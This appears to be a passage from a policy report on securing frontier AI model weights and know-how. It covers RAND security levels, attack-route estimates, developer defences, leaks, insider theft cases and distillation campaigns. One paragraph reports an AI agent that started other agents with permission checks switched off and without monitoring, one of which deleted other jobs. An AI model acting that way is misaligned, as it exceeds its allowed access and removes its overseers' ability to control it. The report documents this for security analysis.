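| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access |

The step from SL3 to SL5 is very large, because a state's top-priority operation may have a thousand times the budget of a crime syndicate. RAND defines the first four levels by what a system can "likely" stop, but SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

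The study lists 38 routes to the weights in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Others involve suppliers, physical access to buildings, or recruiting and threatening staff. The specialists estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. Here are six of the estimates:

| Route | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
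| Deceiving staff into giving access | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Going through a supplier's services or equipment | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
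| Armed break-in | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These figures assume an average technology company at SL1, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. They therefore don't measure the chance of stealing a frontier model. They are also rounded expert opinion, like the answers to Lugar's survey on nuclear attacks. The experts agreed fairly well about criminals but much less about states, whose best operations rarely become public.

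A developer also has to withstand repeated attempts, so a defence that stops 19 attacks out of 20 may not be good enough. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a leading state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year against all its targets. Suppose it aimed ten of them at one developer, and each had a 5% chance of getting the weights. The chance that at least one succeeded that year would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, and real attempts would not be independent, since both sides learn from each one.

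Strong protection against one kind of theft does not make up for weak protection against others. A company with excellent defences against hackers can still lose its weights if a thief bribes an engineer or finds a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

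Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because outsiders may miss defences, but they may also miss weaknesses, and Anthropic's own publications support much of the assessment.

Anthropic has its own tiers of protection, called AI Safety Levels. Its ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3 but is weaker in one important respect. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 is meant to protect weights against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, nor about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary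 access.

RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with where the Financial Times placed Anthropic. The gap matters because insiders committed most of the known thefts of Soviet nuclear material. At an AI developer, insiders may also include staff of other companies, since Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

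Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again left sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope. The company added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet withstand them. The blogger thezvi, in a detailed commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the company for staying at ASL-3 when the theft of its newest unreleased model would be "extremely bad".

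Outside observers disagree slightly on whether frontier companies have reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, calls their security "broadly equivalent" to it. Whether they have reached SL3 affects how well they could stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but neither view implies they could keep out a determined state.

Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons, according to a summary on ai.rud.is. Developers are adding data centres run by different providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences are improving. And as developers make it harder to copy a model's abilities through its answers, attackers have more reason to steal the weights instead.

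### How the defences work

Anthropic's February report lists ten main controls on its weights. An outsider who stole an employee's password would also need a physical security key and a device that Anthropic has approved. If the attacker took over a privileged login anyway, it would expire within an hour. Access to the weights also requires a second employee's approval. Technical restrictions stop anyone from saving the weights to storage outside the company's control, and monitoring software checks for unusual behaviour throughout.

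An insider faces far fewer obstacles. A researcher already has the key, the approved device and a good reason to ask for access, and the second employee may approve a colleague's request without much thought. Smirnov had a similar advantage as an insider at Podolsk.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. This works because the weights are so large. Two terabytes, a plausible size for a large model, is 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the minimum time needed to copy it:

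| Outgoing speed | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

A thief could copy the weights over a weekend at one gigabit a second, but at ten megabits a second the copying would take more than two weeks, which gives the security team longer to notice. A limit that low does not have to slow down customers much, because text takes up little space. If a service's models write 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its answers need only 3.2 megabits a second.

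Staff, however, need to move large files, including the weights when a new data centre opens. This may help explain why the specialists RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

A patient thief could also send the data slowly enough to look like normal traffic, much as Smirnov stayed within his plant's allowance for losses. Compressing the model or splitting it between several connections would shorten the transfer. A limit enforced only by software fails if the attacker gains control of that software, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware.

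Delaying a theft helps only if somebody notices it in time. Nevo and colleagues write that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a delay of eighteen days is short by comparison. An incident at Anthropic shows how a gap in monitoring can go unseen. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and none of them were monitored. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, a disruption that copying a file would not have caused.

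Another defence is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory even while the computer is using it. Normally a model's weights must be readable while the model runs, so an attacker who controls the machine can copy them. With confidential computing, only a protected part of the chip can read them. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step towards protecting weights, although in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for live services.

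### What has leaked so far

The clearest leak of a leading model's weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could not get them back, and that July it published the next version's weights itself.

Including this leak, Nevo and colleagues count one known case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, "and arguably two". The possible second case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks came from people outside the developer who had received the weights legitimately, so they show the danger of giving out copies but not how well a company can protect weights it keeps to itself.

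The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and none has come to light since. Intruders have reached other parts of the leading companies. According to attacksurfaceai, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology.

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and reported that they had not reached any weights or customer data. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model by cutting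 off their access.

A larger intrusion followed in October 2026. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, published by eSecurity Planet that month, reported Anthropic's confirmation that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

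The 2026 intruders got in through a supplier or its software, one of the routes RAND's specialists rated as most likely to work. Neither incident directly tested the defences around the weights, but they show that companies with large security budgets can overlook a weakness for weeks, and that attackers can find one without state backing.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and a state that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet. Several national security specialists told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights, and a 25% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The lack of a confirmed theft should lower that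 person's estimate only to 43%.

Theft may also have been rare, since a state could often wait a few months for a comparable open-weight model instead of risking an operation. That reason gets weaker if a company keeps its strongest model to itself.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

By December 2026, leading AI companies held discoveries that might be valuable to a foreign state as soon as it stole them. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that the companies' recent undisclosed findings posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards, which protect financial systems, communications and sensitive government information.

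A spy who obtained such findings could use them on messages that other states have already intercepted. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data now to decrypt it later. New encryption protects future messages but not copies already collected.

Limits on outgoing data would do little to protect these findings. A proof or a short program is far smaller than a model, so it could leave in one email, on a phone or in someone's memory. In this respect the findings are more like the weapon drawings in the Tinner files than uranium. The weights are still worth stealing, because a state that had them could try to repeat the discoveries and look for more. It would need enough compute and people who knew what to ask the model, but the most capable states have both.

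### Why SL5 would take years

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5. They suggested that developing the necessary measures and putting them in place might take about five years, or until 2029 if work had started immediately. This estimate was only an example, and faster AI-assisted engineering could shorten the work. But some of it involves designing hardware, rebuilding data centres and vetting suppliers, which software alone cannot do.

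Weights are hard to guard mainly because customers use the models over the internet. A developer earns money from its weights only while they are running, so it can't lock them in a vault for years as a government can with uranium. RAND proposes a specialised device that holds the weights, accepts questions and returns answers, but has no way to release the weights. Banks and other organisations already use similar devices to protect encryption keys. But a frontier model is far larger than a key and needs many powerful chips working together, so engineers would have to build something new.

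Every other copy of the weights would have to stay on a network with no outside connection. Staff would work there under supervision, and strict rules would prevent even authorised people from taking large amounts of data out. The company would have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, so that an attacker who defeats several still cannot reach the weights. RAND expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to meet these requirements.

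A major drawback of these security measures would be slower work. Researchers who now test an idea within minutes might have to wait for approval or travel to a secure room. If a service for customers failed, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, so the service might stay offline for longer. Some of RAND's specialists wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. According to Mehta, Rosen also expects isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting staff access to slow model development.

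Each company has a reason to wait, because a developer that accepted these delays alone could fall behind its competitors, while other people would bear most of the harm from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should "be required to". A common rule would address part of the problem by slowing all the competitors it covered. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. That would also help, because a company cannot prepare well for attacks that only intelligence agencies know about.

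Voluntary commitments have been less definite. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that developers promise to protect their weights against stronger attackers as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic used to list specific controls it required for each of its tiers, but dropped the lists because it found them too rigid. It now plans "moonshot R&D for security", which it aims to complete by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, the August report describes only marginal progress on that and related plans.

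The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about whether SL5 would be worth the cost. Some thought the measures for SL3 would already stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. If the second group is right, SL5 could still make a theft slower and more expensive, and leave fewer states able to attempt it.

A developer could start by keeping its unreleased models on an isolated network. These models have no outside customers, so no product would go offline. But the developer's own staff want to use them straight away, and Anthropic already uses its models heavily for coding and research. Isolating the newest model would therefore slow down work on the next one.

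## How AI know-how leaves with people

A researcher who changes jobs can help a new employer train a strong model without taking any weights. Some researchers take files, such as code or chip specifications. Others remember specific secrets, such as a training method that worked or an expensive one that failed. All of them take their general skills, such as the ability to work out why a training run on thousands of chips has stalled. Some of Khan's customers lacked this same kind of tacit knowledge.

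### What the law can restrain

American trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In principle it covers secrets people remember as well as those in files, but remembering a method doesn't leave the record that copying a file usually does. The law does not cover general skill, which belongs to the employee. Nearly all noncompete agreements are also unenforceable in California, where most American frontier developers are based.

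A company that sues a rival over trade secrets must show that the rival received and used them, not just that it hired someone who knew them, as the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. Use is especially hard to prove in AI. An expert can compare two pieces of source code line by line, but can rarely tell from a model's weights which methods produced them.

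### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the chips that train its AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying confidential material into the notes application on his work laptop in May 2022. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 500 files describing Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The indictment does not mention model weights.

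A few weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company, and while he was in China a colleague scanned his badge at its California office.

Google noticed a new batch of uploads in December 2023. When questioned, Ding said he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. According to The Wire China, Google received a tip on 29 December that he had been pitching a company to investors in Beijing. Google searched his earlier activity only after that tip, and found the other files 19 months after the first upload. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google's systems had logged the transfers, so a full search when the company first questioned him would probably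 have exposed them three weeks earlier.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and thought the evidence suggested only that Ding hoped to "make money off the Chinese government."

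The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that had backed Zhisuan (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

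### xAI's suits

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and worked on every part of the technology behind its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files to his own storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. It also alleges that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

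The complaint gives only xAI's side, but it says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. If he did, that is strong evidence that he took files, but not that OpenAI ever saw them. On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, the court granted a temporary restraining order against Li.

xAI then sued OpenAI as well, over eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. It accused two of them of taking source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself. She dismissed an amended version in June and did not allow another.

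Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin, in her second ruling, considered asking about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring. A ban on such questions would make it hard to hire anyone with experience. But a candidate who answers them fully may give away a good deal of the old employer's know-how, and that employer will probably never find out.

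### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team. Prosecutors say he wrapped a recording device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter. The device was there for several days before someone found it on 30 September. Unlike Ding and Li, who had legitimate access to what they allegedly copied, Alfozan is accused of trying to collect information his job did not give him access to.

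ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) describes the dispute over his motives. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture and that he was days away from flying to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, planned to spend his paternity leave there and was about to become an American citizen.

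Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

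### Where researchers come from and go

Far more know-how moves legally than through theft. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were about eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Each engineer who moved knew something about how their former employer trained its models.

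Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told Congress in April 2026 that about 38% of top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions took their first degrees in China (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). The figure comes from 2022 data. It includes universities, so the share at frontier developers could be quite different.

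China also trains many researchers who never leave. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. Returning researchers may have helped DeepSeek, but they did not make up most of its staff.

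China and the United States both restrict some of this movement. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, so the employer may need a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents such as Alfozan. In September 2025 the United States also put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire foreign engineers. The stated purpose of the fee was to protect American jobs.

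Companies have their own rules. Google told staff to report any remote work abroad and automatically limited the network access of those travelling to certain countries, including China. The network limits make it harder to download company files while in Beijing, but they don't affect files that someone uploaded in California months earlier.

Pay may keep people from leaving better than travel rules do. Small grants mattered to poorly paid Soviet weapons scientists but wouldn't matter to someone in Li's position. Shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early are a stronger reason to stay. Prosecutors say Alfozan told his Saudi contact that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. That incentive weakens once the employee can sell the shares, as Li did just before he resigned.

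### How much a few people can transfer

New companies provide the best evidence of what a small group can do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now makes some of the world's strongest models. xAI, whose founders had worked at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, released its first model in November 2023. It still had only about 20 engineers the following February, but by mid-2025 it claimed that Grok 4 was among the most advanced models in the world. So a few experienced people can apparently bring most of what a new developer needs to know, without stealing any files.

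These companies also had enormous amounts of money, and xAI says it spent billions on its technology. Ding had documents about one of the world's best AI computing systems, but his start-up could not build a copy without a chip manufacturer, thousands of chips and a skilled team. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Mahmood, testifying before the acquittal, thought the documents could substantially accelerate Chinese AI development. They might have done so at a large company that already made its own chips, but there is no public evidence that they reached one.

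A recruit's most valuable knowledge may be what not to try. Mahmood says many frontier developers use the vast majority of their computing power for research and experiments. Suppose a developer uses 80 units of compute on experiments and 20 on the final training run. A rival whose recruits know enough to skip half the experiments would need 60 units instead of 100, and one whose recruits could skip them all would still need 20. A rival with only 10 units could not train the same model, however many people it hired, unless it found a more efficient method or took longer.

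Methods can also spread without anyone changing jobs. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the details of its training secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its main training method. Knowing that OpenAI had succeeded may have helped DeepSeek almost as much as knowing OpenAI's method would have. DeepSeek may also have started before o1 came out, so four months is not a reliable measure of how long copying takes.

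Mahmood puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average. He argues that independent work would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap, and that distillation explains it better. But published papers and researchers changing jobs could also produce a steady gap. The seven months are a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread by all routes together, and don't show how much of that spread came from people moving.

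Developers publish less about their best models than they used to. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A company that invented something comparable today would probably keep it secret for a while. California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI failed to block the law in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). But the summaries only have to be high-level, so a competitor could not use them to reproduce a model. As companies publish less, their employees' knowledge becomes more valuable to rivals.

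### Vetting and compartments

Mahmood argues that a company's secrets are only as safe as its least trustworthy researcher. He points out that China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and that Chinese spies put heavy pressure on Chinese researchers abroad. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, says AI companies handle technology that is key to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors.

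Background checks that look for debts, undisclosed second jobs or contact with foreign officials could catch some insiders. Ding, for example, had an undisclosed company. Screening by nationality is much cruder. A company might have 1,000 researchers, 380 of whom trained in China. If four of those 380 and one of the other 620 would pass on secrets, the China-trained researchers would be more than six times as likely as the others to leak. Excluding all 380 would stop four leaks, but the company would lose 376 innocent researchers and still have one leaker.

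Nobody knows the real proportions by nationality, and court cases can't establish them because investigators decide where to look. Ding and Li are Chinese, Alfozan is Saudi, and the three people charged in February 2026 with stealing Google's phone-processor secrets are Iranian. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

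Suspicion can also drive away the people a country most wants to keep. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California, because it suspected him of communist ties. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Towards the end of a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In results published in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Those scientists may not actually leave, and few of the people surveyed worked for AI companies, but if a frontier developer lost even a tenth of its researchers this way, its rivals could gain more than they would from a theft.

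Compartments limit each employee to the information their job requires, without singling out any nationality. Ding took files that Google had already restricted to staff whose work related to them, including him. Narrower limits might have kept him from the chip designs, since his job was to write software. Li's access to all of xAI's technology would have been harder to limit, because a company with 20 engineers needs people who can work on everything.

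Researchers solve problems more slowly when they can't see each other's work. At Los Alamos in the 1940s, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists, over the army's objections. This probably sped up the bomb, but it also gave Klaus Fuchs more to tell the Soviet Union. An AI developer can restrict access to code and documents with fairly little disruption. Stopping researchers from discussing which experiments failed would slow its work much more, but that is what a competitor would most want to learn from the people it hires.

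## How AI capability is extracted by querying models and supplied by smuggled chips

A developer can use distillation to learn from a rival's model without stealing the model's weights or hiring the rival's researchers. The developer still needs compute, and a company that cannot legally buy the best chips may buy smuggled ones or rent chips in another country. American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing all of this. There is good evidence that some do, but much less about how far it has helped them.

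### How distillation works

The developer starts with a "student", a model it already has and wants to improve. It writes or collects many tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher". It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the programs to see which ones work. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to give the teacher's good answers.

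Models write one token at a time, and training measures the student's error on each token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability p, the error is −ln p, which is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.7 when p is 50%. Training lowers the average error over millions of tokens. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student was also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible answer. A customer of a commercial model usually gets only the finished text, so the customer's student model learns less from each example.

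The most useful examples include the teacher's reasoning, known as its chain of thought, because it shows the student how to reach the answer. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades to train the student by trial and error.

Much distillation is ordinary. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, adds that academics distil commercial models all the time, and that most people consider this legitimate as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor.

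The disputed campaigns break the providers' terms because their purpose is to build a competitor. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers have to hide who they are. According to Anthropic, these developers usually go through a reseller that opens accounts with false identities and stolen cards.

Whether this counts as theft is less clear. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts argued that a model's output has no copyright. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that charges of unauthorised access may fit better, because the campaigns used false credentials, but prosecutors could hardly enforce them against people in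 China.

### The allegations

The first detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. It described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude for three Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven such developers.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
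|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

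The September figures add up to nearly 190 million exchanges, about twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much to compare properly. Also, not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way, and it saved at least some of the answers for training.

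The forwarding also leaked information in the other direction. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person, and the data went to an American company. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and has not published the underlying records, but it does describe how it identified the companies. It says the technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own services. It also says it detected MiniMax's querying while it was still under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

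Other American developers have reported similar extraction attempts. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs in bulk, and Google reported attempts against Gemini. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) described a June letter in which Anthropic made that accusation. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

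The US government made stronger accusations than the companies did. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their AI development.

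Some mistakes make the advisory less convincing. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone build on, so the agencies seem to have mixed permitted uses with forbidden ones.

### The case of Kimi K3

The most disputed claim concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026. On 22 July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

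According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 actually launched on 9 June, so Moonshot had about five weeks, which is still too short to train a large model from scratch. But developers usually add distilled examples near the end of training, and MiniMax's switch shows that a company can start collecting from a new model within a day. Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot copied K3 from Fable, but not to the narrower claim that some Fable data went into K3.

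Anthropic's September report gives only limited support to the narrower claim, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models. The agencies repeated the claim about Fable the day before the Chinese government's next reply, but published no evidence for it.

### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce first responded on 27 July, when its spokesperson said the accusations lacked any evidence or legal basis (Ministry of Commerce 2026, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The ministry also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, it described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026,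 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

One defence is that Chinese companies did not do it, and the other is that everyone does. Neither addresses the false accounts, which are the hardest part of the accusation to explain as normal practice.

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer requests for comment on the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

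The charge of hypocrisy has some merit. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books to train its own models, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book (Fortune, 2026). This weakens the argument that Chinese developers are unusual in training on material whose owners object, though it doesn't make using false accounts acceptable.

### How much capability distillation transfers

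Distillation does not give the student model the teacher's weights. Toner told the Senate that distillation can only be part of a larger training process and cannot be used to steal an entire model. The developer must first build a capable student with its own data, methods and compute.

If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, nearly a hundred times as many. But each extracted token is worth far more, because the extracted text shows a strong model solving hard problems. At $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a top model's output, the whole collection would cost less than $4 million.

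Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The results impressed human raters at first, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

Later experiments used stronger student models and included reasoning in the examples, and they worked much better. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on just 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 of the 30 problems to 15, or 17 with a technique that made it reason for longer. A thousand examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably taught it to use mathematics it had already learned.

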